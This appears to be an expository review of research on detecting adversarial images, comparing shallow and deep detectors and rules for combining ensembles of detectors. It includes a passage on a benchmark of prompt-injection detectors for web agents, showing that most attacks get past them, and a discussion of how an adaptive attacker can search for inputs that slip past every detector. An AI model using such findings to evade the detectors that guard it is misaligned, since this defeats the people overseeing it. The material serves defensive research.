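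A shallow detector may be easier to train well. Training a deep network adjusts its weights in small steps and can get stuck in a poor solution. Training logistic regression or a support vector machine doesn't have this problem, so it reliably finds the best solution for the features provided.

### Five detectors on medical scans

The most direct comparison comes from Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*. They used three collections of medical images: CT scans with 2,600 lung nodules, mammograms with 1,696 lesions, and MRI scans with 4,000 brain lesions. For each collection, they trained a VGG16 network to classify lesions as malignant or not, then attacked each network with FGSM, PGD and BIM.

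Two of the detectors were deep networks pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet-121. The other three were logistic regression, a random forest and an SVM. All five were trained on clean scans and BIM versions of the same scans, then tested on a shared set of images, half of them clean. The table shows their accuracy against PGD with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.004, which is about one brightness step out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

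| Detector | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.1% | 75.6% | 93.9% |
| SVM | 92.6% | 74.4% | 83.9% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

On CT scans and mammograms, both deep detectors beat all three shallow ones. On MRI, logistic regression came first, and the random forest beat DenseNet but not ResNet.

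Joel and colleagues tested three attacks, each at two size limits, for a total of six settings per type of scan. A deep detector did best in all six settings for both CT scans and mammograms. On MRI scans, logistic regression beat both deep detectors in all six settings, leading the better of the two by between 0.9 and 5.1 percentage points. The smallest of these leads could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain a lead in every setting.

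Averaged over all 18 settings, DenseNet scored 95.5% and ResNet 95.3%, compared with 88.4% for logistic regression, 84.0% for the SVM and 83.6% for the random forest. Joel and colleagues conclude that the deep detectors were more consistently robust. The averages support that conclusion, but it would be poor advice for a hospital that only wants to protect an MRI classifier.

The experiment doesn't show why MRI was different. A shortage of training data is probably not the reason, because the MRI collection was the largest of the three. Training may have gone wrong, as it did in one of Metzen and colleagues' tests. DenseNet's result is consistent with that explanation, since logistic regression found a better boundary using features from the same kind of network.

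### What the shallow detectors were reading

All three shallow detectors received features that a DenseNet-121 had extracted from the scans. The experiment therefore compares ways of making the final decision after a deep network has processed the images. It doesn't show how logistic regression would do on raw pixels, and there is little reason to expect it to do well. Carlini and Wagner remark that a simple linear detector classifies poorly on raw pixel values, so they aren't surprised that it can't detect adversarial images either.

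The shallow detectors used features from DenseNet, while the attacks targeted VGG16. This is practical because the detectors need no access to VGG16's internals, but it may also be a weakness, because a perturbation that disrupts VGG16 may not change DenseNet's features much. On mammograms attacked with PGD at 0.004, DenseNet trained as a detector scored 99.9%, while logistic regression on DenseNet features scored 75.6%. Training the whole network for detection evidently helped a great deal in this case.

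### Smaller perturbations and hidden false alarms

Halving the size limit hurt some detectors much more than others. The next table shows accuracy on MRI scans at both limits.

| Attack and limit | ResNet50 | DenseNet-121 | Logistic regression | SVM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.004 | 73.3% | 90.0% | 95.1% | 84.1% | 96.5% |
| PGD, 0.004 | 90.0% | 80.5% | 93.9% | 83.9% | 86.9% |
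| BIM, 0.004 | 85.8% | 75.8% | 87.0% | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| FGSM, 0.008 | 89.1% | 94.4% | 95.3% | 84.1% | 97.9% |
| PGD, 0.008 | 92.2% | 93.5% | 95.3% | 84.1% | 97.9% |
| BIM, 0.008 | 88.4% | 91.7% | 95.3% | 84.1% | 97.9% |

The random forest was the best detector against BIM at a perturbation limit of 0.008 and the worst at 0.004. But on mammograms, ResNet scored 100% against every attack at both limits.

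Detection became harder still for perturbations below 0.004, although these also reduce the classifier's accuracy less. Joel and colleagues found that training on smaller perturbations helps a detector recognise small perturbations, unless they are so small that the detector can't learn to tell adversarial images from clean ones. Metzen and colleagues had similarly found that detectors trained on small perturbations usually recognised large ones, but not the reverse.

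At the limit of 0.008, each shallow detector had the same accuracy on all three attacks. This suggests that the detectors caught every adversarial scan and that their only errors were false alarms on the clean half of the test set, which is the same for every attack. If so, the false-positive rate was about 4% for the random forest, 9% for logistic regression and 32% for the SVM.

If the same trained detectors produced both sets of results, these rates and the scores at 0.004 imply that the forest caught only about 46% of the BIM scans at that strength. The SVM would have caught about 94%, but it would also have flagged nearly a third of the clean scans. Joel and colleagues report only accuracy at one threshold per detector, so their experiment does not compare the detectors at equal false-positive rates. Some of logistic regression's lead over the deep networks might disappear if it did.

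VGG16's accuracy under attack is also odd. It classified 75.4% of clean CT scans correctly and 25.6% of those altered by PGD at 0.004. For mammograms the figures were 76.4% and 23.9%, and for MRI 92.4% and 7.65%. Each pair adds up to about 100%, as we would expect if the attack reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. If so, the attack corrected VGG16's diagnosis for about a quarter of the CT scans and mammograms, and a detector got credit for catching these images even though they did no harm.

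Joel and colleagues also measured how much a detector helps the classifier. They used ResNet to remove suspicious scans from a mixture of half clean scans and half BIM scans at 0.004, and counted any clean scan it removed as an error. VGG16's accuracy on the mixture rose from about 50% to 75.6% for CT and 76.4% for mammograms, the same as on clean scans. For MRI it rose to 74.1%, which is 18 points below its accuracy on clean scans. Retraining the classifier on adversarial scans worked better for MRI, giving 87.9% accuracy. Joel and colleagues did not repeat the test with logistic regression as the detector.

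### Features from the attacked network itself

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) had earlier reported much higher scores for shallow detectors on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin-lesion photographs. Their detectors took their input from the layers of the target classifier itself, a ResNet-50, instead of a separate network. They attacked only images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the three image collections and four attacks.

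| Detector | Features | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Kernel density | 99.3% | 100% |
| Random forest | Activations of a late layer | 98.7% | 100% |
| SVM | Quantised activations of that layer | 86.5% | 99.95% |
| Logistic regression | Local intrinsic dimensionality | 64.8% | 99.6% |

Kernel density measures how close an image's activations are to those of training images from the same class. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many directions the data spread in around an image, using the distances to its nearest neighbours. Logistic regression appears at both the top and the bottom of the table, so the choice of features mattered far more than the choice of algorithm.

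Using activations from a late layer may explain part of the forest's success. The classifier computes its label from these activations in a single step, so an attack can't change the label without changing them. An attack on VGG16, however, need not change the features of a separate DenseNet. This could be one reason Ma and colleagues' forest did so well while Joel and colleagues' forest reached only 59% to 79% accuracy on mammograms, although the two groups used different scans and measures.

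Ma and colleagues did not test a deep detector, so their scores can't show that a shallow one is better. They also warn that the results don't apply to ordinary photographs, where detectors based on kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality often score below 80% against some attacks. They attribute the difference to the fairly simple patterns that the network learns from medical images. An attack shifts the network's attention from the lesion to irrelevant regions, which produces very unusual activations. In a photograph of a cat, by contrast, the attention may only move from the ear to the face.

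The task can be much harder with ImageNet photographs, as Gao (2020) shows in *Improved Detection of Adversarial Images Using Deep Neural Networks*. Gao smoothed each image with one of two noise filters and ran MobileNet, a small image classifier, on the original and smoothed versions. The detector's only feature was the average change in MobileNet's five highest class scores. Smoothing should change the prediction more if the image is adversarial.

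Four classical algorithms take this one number as input: nearest neighbours, a decision tree, a random forest and an SVM. Their detection rates for single attacks ranged from 36% to 74%, with the SVM highest. On a mixture of FGSM and BIM images, the best overall rate was 67%. Gao does not give a false-positive rate, which matters because flagging half of the images at random would catch about half of the attacks and raise false alarms on about half of the clean images. Gao also had adversarial versions of only 100 photographs and used half of the data for testing, so a single image could change a detection rate by about two points. All four algorithms had little information to use, and Gao did not compare them with a deep detector.

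Results were better on satellite and aerial images. In *Deep Learning Based Adversarial Images Detection*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) combined features from two layers of a convolutional network and tried several classical algorithms on them. An SVM did best, with 94.5%. This study, too, compared shallow detectors only with each other, so it doesn't show how a deep one would have done.

### Cost, training data and unfamiliar attacks

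A shallow detector is not necessarily faster than a deep one. Logistic regression on DenseNet features still requires running DenseNet on every image, so any time saved is mainly in training. Ma and colleagues' detectors avoid this extra computation by reusing activations that the classifier has already computed, as does Metzen and colleagues' deep detector. Only detectors based on pixel statistics, such as the 51 numbers in FeatureLens, need no deep network.

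The classical algorithm can itself be slow. *SafetyNet* (2017), the source of the quantised activations that Ma and colleagues tested, uses an SVM that scores an image's activation code $c$ as

$$f(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i y_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert c-c_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + b.$$

Each $c_i$ is a stored example, $y_i$ is its label (clean or adversarial), and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. The detector must compare every new image with all $N$ stored examples. *FADER* (2020) notes that some detectors do this at several layers, which greatly increases the time per image. To reduce this time, it replaces the SVM with a small neural network that compares the image with a fixed number of examples.

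Shallow detectors can work with little training data. Ma and colleagues had only 426 skin images for training, yet their random forest had an AUROC of at least 98.7% against every attack. They had only 107 images for testing, so the exact figure is uncertain. Deep detectors don't always need tens of thousands of images either. Joel and colleagues' mammogram collection had fewer than 1,700 lesions, and both deep detectors scored at least 98.7% on it. Pretraining on ImageNet probably helped these detectors.

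Performance on unseen attacks is harder to compare. On ImageNet, Metzen and colleagues' deep detector, trained on FGSM, scored 89% against that attack but only 61% against the $L_2$ version of DeepFool. When trained on the $L_\infty$ version of DeepFool, it scored 81% to 91% across all five attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly against other attacks, so neither attack is a safe choice for training in general.

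Ma and colleagues report an AUROC of 100% whenever they trained on FGSM or PGD and tested on the other attacks. But for this test they trained and tested on the same full set of detection images, changing only the attack. The detector had already seen every clean test image, and a random forest can largely memorise its training data. This overlap is a likely cause of the perfect scores, because on skin images the forest scored higher against FGSM after training on PGD (100%) than after training on FGSM itself (98.7%).

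*Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018) reports high accuracy on unseen attacks for an SVM trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Even after training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, the SVM recognised DeepFool images surprisingly well. That test did not compare the SVM with a deep detector.

Joel and colleagues trained all five detectors, shallow and deep, only on BIM, so FGSM and PGD were new to them. Every detector did at least as well against PGD as against BIM in every setting, but this was an easy test because the two attacks are closely related. FGSM was harder for ResNet on MRI, where its accuracy fell to 73.3% at a perturbation size of 0.004, while logistic regression scored 95.1%. On mammograms, ResNet scored 100% in the same test and logistic regression scored 70.4%.

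Few studies from 2025 or 2026 test shallow and deep detectors side by side. Yang and colleagues compare their SVM and XGBoost with a neural network, but it is the small two-layer one described earlier, which uses the same 51 pixel statistics. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a detector for altered pictures of faces that adds two trainable linear layers to CLIP's image features and leaves CLIP unchanged. Like Joel and colleagues' logistic regression, the detector relies on deep features.

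## How are the verdicts of several detectors combined?

Joel and colleagues found that deep detectors did best on CT scans and mammograms, while logistic regression did best on MRI scans. A hospital with all three kinds of scan might therefore run several detectors on every image. Their verdicts will sometimes differ, so the hospital needs a rule for combining them into one.

### The rules

Suppose there are $J$ detectors, and let $v_j(x)$ be 1 if detector $j$ flags image $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest rules count these votes.

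| Rule | Flags the image if |
|---|---|
| Any-flag | $\sum_j v_j(x) \ge 1$ |
| Majority | $\sum_j v_j(x) > J/2$ |
| Unanimity | $\sum_j v_j(x) = J$ |

Some papers call the any-flag rule "minority" voting and unanimity "consensus". *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) uses a version of the any-flag rule based on scores. Each detector's score $D_j(x)$ is above zero when that detector flags the image, and the group's score is $D(x) = \max_j D_j(x)$.

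Counting votes ignores how confident each detector was, as *Ensemble Deep Learning Approaches for AI-Altered Video Detection* (2026) points out. A detector that falls just short of its threshold counts the same as one that sees nothing suspicious at all. A weighted sum keeps this information by using the scores $s_j$ themselves:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j s_j(x))}}.$$

Logistic regression finds the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ that best fit a set of images labeled clean or adversarial. ENAD, the detector in *Unity is strength* (2021), fits its weights this way and flags an image if $p$ is above 0.5. *EnsemHalDet* (2026) uses the same formula to detect false statements by vision-language models. It starts with no detectors and repeatedly adds the one that raises the AUROC most, up to ten.

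Stacking combines the detectors' verdicts by training another classifier on their outputs. Logistic regression is a simple choice for this classifier. Boosted decision trees can learn more complicated rules, such as using one detector's verdict unless another's confidence is very high.

How well a stacked classifier performs depends on the images used to fit it. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) used boosted trees to combine five scores from three detectors of AI-generated images, and tested the combination on 2,000 real and synthetic faces. Trees fitted to a different collection had an AUROC of 98.96%, below the best single detector's 99.61%. Trees refitted to the same collection of faces reached 99.85%. All these AUROCs may be too high, because the real and synthetic faces had different JPEG compression settings.

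Stacking can also go badly wrong when a detector fails to return a score. When Singh and colleagues tested a single-pixel image, four of the five detectors returned no score. The remaining detector gave a 1.9% probability that the image was AI-generated, but the trees returned 99.85% because their training data contained no missing scores. Requiring scores from at least two different kinds of detector would have prevented this error.

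The last rule is based on disagreement among the ensemble's members, which can be ordinary classifiers that label the image, with no separate detectors. If $d(x)$ measures how much their outputs differ, the rule flags the image when $d(x) > \tau$ for some threshold $\tau$. It relies on the classifiers agreeing on clean images and disagreeing on adversarial ones.

### A worked example with three detectors

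Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of adversarial images and flag 5% of clean ones. Their errors are also independent, so when one detector is wrong about an image, the others are no more or less likely to be wrong about it.

The any-flag rule misses an adversarial image only if all three detectors miss it, with probability $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$. It passes a clean image only if all three pass it, so it wrongly flags $1 - 0.95^3 = 14.3\%$ of clean images. A majority vote misses an adversarial image if at least two detectors miss it, with probability $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$. The last column below assumes that one image in 1,000 is adversarial.

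| Rule | Adversarial images missed | Clean images flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Any-flag | 0.1% | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| Unanimity | 27.1% | 0.01% | 85% |

The any-flag rule misses the fewest attacks, but it flags about 20 times as many clean images as the majority vote. A fairer comparison sets the thresholds so that every rule flags 5% of clean images. Each detector can then flag 1.7% of clean images under the any-flag rule and 13.5% under majority voting. If the scores for clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, the any-flag rule misses 0.9% of attacks, the majority vote misses 0.3%, and adding the three scores misses about 0.03%.

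*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) adjusts its thresholds similarly. It sets every member's threshold at the same false-positive rate, then varies that rate to trace the whole curve for the majority vote.

### When detectors make the same mistakes

Now suppose that all three detectors miss the same 8% of attacks, and that each also misses another 2% independently, so each still misses 10% in total. The any-flag rule now misses 8.0% of attacks, 80 times as many as before, and the majority vote misses 8.1%. If false alarms are still independent, the any-flag rule still flags 14.3% of clean images. Compared with a single detector, it catches two more attacks in every hundred but raises nearly three times as many false alarms.

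Adding more detectors of the same kind would hardly help. Zhu (2013), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, estimates that a large group of classifiers with pairwise correlation $\lambda$ behaves like about $1/\lambda$ independent ones. The correlation between two detectors' misses in this example is about 0.78, so even hundreds of them would behave like about 1.3 independent detectors. Zhu describes the estimate as speculative because it relies on a theorem whose conditions are not met.

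Majority voting also needs detectors that are each good enough. For equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, Zhu shows that a large group must have an average detection rate of at least 50% and an average false-positive rate of at most 50%. Otherwise, adding detectors makes the result worse. If each detector catches 40% of attacks independently, three of them catch 35% by majority vote, but 101 catch only about 2%, because the share voting for an alarm settles near 40% and rarely reaches a majority.

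Correlated errors can give a majority vote a higher error rate than its average member, though never more than twice as high, according to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). Suppose detectors A and B both miss one 5% of attacks, B and C miss a different 5%, and A and C miss a third 5%. Each detector misses 10%, but the majority vote misses 15%. The any-flag rule misses none, because one detector always catches the attack. The best rule therefore depends on how the errors overlap, which you can't tell from the individual error rates.

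Detectors that use similar information are likely to make the same errors. *TAD* (2022) combined several detectors of adversarial network traffic, each of which used a different layer of the same neural network. Majority voting and two ways of combining probabilities all performed about as well as a single detector, apparently because the detectors gave the same answer for most inputs. *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* likewise concludes that choosing and training the classifiers matters as much as choosing the rule for combining them.

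### Gains and false alarms in two recent tests

Two recent studies outside image classification measured how these rules perform. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) trained seven spam detectors and tested them on altered spam messages. The hardest alteration replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". The table shows how much of this spam each rule caught, and how many legitimate messages the any-flag rule blocked.

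| Members | Any-flag | Majority | Unanimity | Legitimate messages flagged by any-flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best three | 83.4% | 45.4% | 18.4% | 2.9% |
| All seven | 85.0% | 17.6% | 2.0% | 11.4% |

The best single detector caught 72.4% of the altered spam. The any-flag rule with three members caught 11 percentage points more, at about the same false-positive rate. The other four members caught only another 1.6% of the altered spam but roughly quadrupled the false alarms.

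Majority voting got much worse with seven members, as we would expect from Zhu's result. Each of the seven detectors caught only 29% of this spam on average, well below the 50% that a majority vote needs. Salman and colleagues recommend majority voting or unanimity for bank messages, where blocking a real message is a serious error, but they measured false alarms only for the any-flag rule.

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to take control of an AI agent that reads it. They combined five text-based detectors and, separately, five image-based ones.

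| Detectors | Rule | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Best single detector | 27.7% | 0.1% |
| Text | Any-flag | 30.8% | 1.7% |
| Text | Majority | 5.9% | 0% |
| Image | Best single detector | 38.1% | 0.2% |
| Image | Any-flag | 49.8% | 13.8% |
| Image | Majority | 1.2% | 0% |

The majority vote did badly on text partly because two of the five detectors caught nothing, so the other three all had to agree to raise an alarm.

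In both the text and image results, the detectors tended to miss the same attacks, while their false alarms added up almost exactly as independent errors would. If the text detectors' errors were independent, their individual rates would imply that the any-flag rule catches 46% of attacks and flags 1.7% of harmless inputs. It did flag 1.7%, but it caught only 31% of attacks. For images, independence would imply that the rule catches 56% of attacks and flags 13.9% of harmless inputs, and the actual rates were 50% and 13.8%.

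False alarms also add up when a system checks many parts of one page. On forum comments and issue reports, the any-flag rule wrongly flagged 2.5% of text segments. Pages averaged 6.7 segments, so Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that the rule would wrongly flag about 15.5% of pages.

### An attacker who searches

Even if tests show that three detectors make independent errors, the result applies only to attacks like those tested. In the worked example, 0.1% of images from such attacks pass all three detectors. An adaptive attacker needs only one image that passes all three, and can search for it.

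Blind guessing might be enough. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can compute gradients can search more efficiently by repeatedly changing the image to lower the highest of the three detector scores while keeping the target classifier's label wrong. This can work only if there are misclassified images nearby that all three detectors accept. Error rates on ordinary attacks don't show whether such images exist, because those attacks don't search for them.

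The rule also determines how many detectors the attacker must fool. With three detectors, the attacker must fool all three under the any-flag rule, two under majority voting and only one under unanimity. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024), a majority vote still caught over 92% of malware altered to evade one of its three members, because the other two outvoted it. This protection is weaker when images that fool one detector also fool others, and *Adversarial Example Defenses* found that they often do.

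### Training classifiers to disagree

Classifiers trained on the same images tend to learn similar things, so they may also make similar mistakes. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, tried to prevent this by training five networks together to agree on clean images and disagree on others. The training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \ln p_n^{y}(x) + \lambda \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{n<m} p_n(\tilde{x})^\top p_m(\tilde{x}).$$

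Here $p_n(x)$ lists the probabilities that network $n$ assigns to each label, $p_n^y(x)$ is its probability for the true label, and $\tilde{x}$ is the image with random noise added. The first part is small when every network labels the clean image correctly. The second part is large when pairs of networks agree about the noisy image. If two networks both give "3" a probability of 90% and "8" a probability of 10%, their agreement is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. If one of them swaps those probabilities, the agreement falls to 0.18.

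This penalty applies even when the networks agree on the correct label, so they learn to react differently to small changes that an ordinary classifier would ignore. The training uses only random noise, so the method doesn't need examples of any particular attack.

Each network ranks the labels from most to least likely, starting at 0. The ensemble adds up the ranks for each label, and the lowest total is the image's disagreement score. If three networks rank "3" first and "8" second, and the other two do the reverse, "3" has a total of 2 and "8" has a total of 3, so the score is 2. Bagnall and colleagues flagged images as adversarial if they scored above 2 on MNIST or above 5 on CIFAR-10.

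The next table shows the share of images that the ensemble flagged and the share that it accepted but labelled wrongly. The second share is calculated from the reported detection rates and accuracy on accepted images. In every row except the last, the attacker had full access to the networks but did not try to make them agree.

| Images | MNIST: flagged | MNIST: accepted but wrong | CIFAR-10: flagged | CIFAR-10: accepted but wrong |
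|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9% | 1.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Random noise | 30.4% | 0.2% | 39.2% | 9.8% |
| FGSM | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| BIM | 99.7% | 0.3% | 48.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepFool | 45.0% | 13.8% | 42.6% | 35.2% |
| CW | 97.7% | 0.1% | 68.1% | 29.9% |
| CW, oblivious attacker | 3.4% | 17.0% | 6.4% | 46.8% |

The ensemble stopped nearly all FGSM images, but about half of the BIM images on CIFAR-10 got through with a wrong label. It also flagged 30% to 39% of images with harmless random noise. These false alarms would be a serious problem for a camera in poor light, where noise is common.

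The oblivious CW attacker evaded the alarm far more often than the one with full access. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble flagged only slightly more of the oblivious attacker's images than of clean ones. One possible explanation is that the attack transfers between networks. An image that strongly resembles the wrong class to one network may look that way to all five, so they give the same label and raise no alarm. The ensemble still classified about half of these images correctly, more than it did of the images made with full access.

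Bagnall and colleagues also used BIM to increase both the classification error and the networks' agreement. On CIFAR-10, one weighting of the two aims cut the share of flagged images from 48.8% to 27.1%. The share accepted with a wrong label barely changed, at 49.4%, because more images kept their correct label. Weighting the aims equally cut the flagged share to 7.9% and the share accepted with a wrong label to 37%.

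## Does combining different algorithms catch more adversarial images?

Bagnall and colleagues trained five networks to disagree about altered images, but some attacks still evaded all five. A heterogeneous ensemble seeks more variety by combining detectors built on different algorithms, since an image that looks normal by one measure may look abnormal by another. ENAD, mentioned earlier for its use of logistic regression, is one such ensemble. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues presented it in a 2021 preprint and a revised 2023 journal article, both titled *Unity is strength*.

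ENAD combines a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, one based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and a one-class support vector machine. All three are shallow detectors that use deep features from the target classifier. ENAD therefore tests whether combining different shallow detectors helps. It can't show whether a shallow detector beats a deep one, because Craighero and colleagues neither included a deep detector in the ensemble nor built one for comparison.

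### Three measures of an unusual image

The three detectors start from the same numbers. As an image passes through the target classifier, ENAD records the activations at four points in a DenseNet or five in a ResNet. Each layer has many channels, which are grids of activations that respond to different patterns. ENAD averages each channel over the whole image, so a layer with 100 channels gives a list of 100 numbers, written $h$.

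The Mahalanobis detector measures how far $h$ lies from the average list $\mu_c$ for training images of class $c$:

$$(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. Dividing by it gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 100 and 1. An image 3 units from the average in the first feature has a distance of 0.09, while one 3 units away in the second has a distance of 9. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class. It first nudges the image slightly towards that class, which helps to separate clean from adversarial images.

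LID looks at an image's neighbours instead of class averages. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances from $h$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours among clean images, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest of them, then

$$\text{LID} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i}{r_{\max}}\right)^{-1}.$$

LID is about 1.7 for four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, as if the data lay roughly along a line, and about 12.5 for neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. Similar distances indicate a high dimension because most of a point's neighbours are almost equally far away in a space with many directions. The detector is based on the assumption that adversarial images have higher LID than clean ones.

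A one-class support vector machine learns what clean images look like and rejects anything too different. Like the support vector machine in *SafetyNet*, it compares an image with stored examples $s$, but here every example is clean:

$$\sum_s \alpha_s \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert h^* - s\rVert^2\right) - \rho.$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ and the constant $\rho$ come from training, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The list $h^*$ is $h$ after whitening, which subtracts the class average and rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable. In one test against CW, whitening raised the detector's AUROC from 82.6% to 90.2%.

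Whitening also makes this detector similar to the Mahalanobis one, because the squared length of a whitened list equals its Mahalanobis distance from the class average. Craighero and colleagues found that these two detectors' scores were more correlated than those of either other pair. LID is the most distinct of the three, so ENAD's detectors are less varied than their names suggest.

Each detector in ENAD produces one score per layer, and logistic regression combines all the scores, 12 in total for DenseNet. Craighero and colleagues also used logistic regression to combine the layer scores of each detector they tested alone, so any advantage for ENAD comes from combining different detectors.

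### Tests against a familiar attack

The main test used a DenseNet and a ResNet, each trained separately on the small images of CIFAR-10 (ten classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs). Each trained classifier faced four attacks, FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW, which made 24 settings. For each clean image, Craighero and colleagues made an adversarial version and a version with random noise that the classifier still labelled correctly. The noisy images counted as harmless, so a detector could not score well just by recognising noise. This precaution is useful because a detector can mistake harmless noise for an attack, as Bagnall and colleagues' ensemble often did.

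When the detectors were fitted and tested on the same attack, ENAD had the best AUROC in 22 of the 24 settings, including one tie. In the journal version, Craighero and colleagues report 21 of 24 because they also count two other performance measures. The next table shows the AUROC against DeepFool, one of the two hardest attacks to detect.

| Network and images | LID | Mahalanobis | One-class SVM | ENAD |
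|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 89.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 78.5% | 79.3% | 83.1% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 91.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 91.6% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 69.9% | 85.2% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 92.3% | 95.7% | 95.6% | 96.2% |

ENAD's lead over the best single detector ranged from 0.4 to 4.1 percentage points here. The largest lead, for DenseNet on CIFAR-10, cut the chance of ranking an adversarial image below a clean one from 14.8% to 10.6%. The lead averaged about 2.0 points for DeepFool, 1.6 for CW and 0.6 for BIM across the six combinations of network and dataset. ENAD brought no gain for FGSM, where the best single detector always scored at least 99.6%, leaving almost no room for improvement.

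ENAD also has a practical benefit not fully reflected in these leads, which is that users don't have to pick one detector in advance. The best single detector varies by setting, so they would sometimes pick badly. LID, for example, did best in the first row of the table but worst in all the others.

Logistic regression worked well for combining the scores. In the journal version, Craighero and colleagues compared it with AutoGluon, a program that automatically tries and combines boosted trees, neural networks and other algorithms. AutoGluon never outperformed ENAD. A majority vote of the three detectors generally did worse than both ENAD and AutoGluon, which fits the earlier point that votes discard information about confidence. ENAD takes about as much computation as running all three detectors, and the one-class SVM accounts for most of it.

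### Do the detectors catch different images?

Craighero and colleagues attribute the gain to adversarial images that one detector catches and another misses. For each pair of detectors, they counted the images caught by both, by only one and by neither. Both detectors caught most of the images, but only one caught a substantial number, especially for DeepFool and CW. When they compared LID with the one-class SVM on CW attacks against ResNet on SVHN, one detector alone caught 4,168 images and the other alone caught 7,680.

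Such counts are weaker evidence than they look. Any two imperfect detectors will differ on some images. If two detectors each catch 80% of attacks and their errors are independent, 32% of attacks will trigger exactly one of them. The counts also depend on each detector's threshold, so two detectors that rank images identically will still differ if one is stricter. Even when the differences are real, an ensemble helps only if its combined score catches the extra attacks without flagging more clean images.

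A better check is to leave out one detector and see how much the ensemble's score drops. Craighero and colleagues tested every pair this way. For DeepFool attacks on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the best single detector scored 85.2% and all three together scored 89.4%. LID scored 89.0% with the one-class SVM and 88.5% with Mahalanobis distance. The one-class SVM and Mahalanobis distance, which are closely related, scored only 86.5% together. Most of the gain therefore came from pairing LID with either of the others, and the third detector added very little.

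On ResNet, however, with the same images and attack, the two related methods made the best pair, at 92.5%, although all the pairs were within one point of each other. Mixing dissimilar methods helped most on DenseNet, where LID was strong by itself, and less on ResNet, where LID was the weakest of the three methods.

### Fitted to one attack, tested on another

In practice, we can't be sure which attack a detector will face. Craighero and colleagues therefore fitted everything, including the logistic regression weights and each detector's settings, on FGSM and tested the result on BIM, DeepFool and CW. FGSM takes the least computation of the four attacks, so it is a tempting choice for training.

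ENAD has the best AUROC in 7 of these 18 settings, the one-class SVM in 9 and the Mahalanobis detector in 2. Craighero and colleagues correctly conclude that either ENAD or the one-class SVM does best in almost all of the settings, but this groups the ensemble with one of its own members. The averages below come from their individual results for the same 18 combinations of network, images and attack.

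| Detector | Mean AUROC, fitted on the same attack | Mean AUROC, fitted on FGSM | Settings won when fitted on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 87.3% | 73.8% | 0 |
| Mahalanobis | 92.9% | 88.2% | 2 |
| One-class SVM | 93.3% | 90.3% | 9 |
| ENAD | 94.9% | 87.1% | 7 |

ENAD goes from first place to third. On SVHN it did not win a single setting, and the one-class SVM won all six.

The worst result was for DenseNet and CIFAR-100, with BIM as the new attack. ENAD scored 60.3%, little better than chance, even though two of its three members, the Mahalanobis detector and the one-class SVM, scored 98.1% and 95.8% on their own. The third member, LID, scored 31.5%. This is well below chance and means that LID usually ranked BIM images as less suspicious than clean ones.

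A weighted sum can fail in this way even when most of its detectors work. Suppose three detectors each have a weight of 1, and each scores an FGSM image 3 units higher than a clean image. The FGSM image's total is then 9 units higher. If another attack raises two of the scores by 3 but lowers the third by 8, the total is 2 units lower than the clean image's, so the ensemble ranks the attacked image as cleaner than the clean one. A majority vote of the three detectors could still catch the attack.

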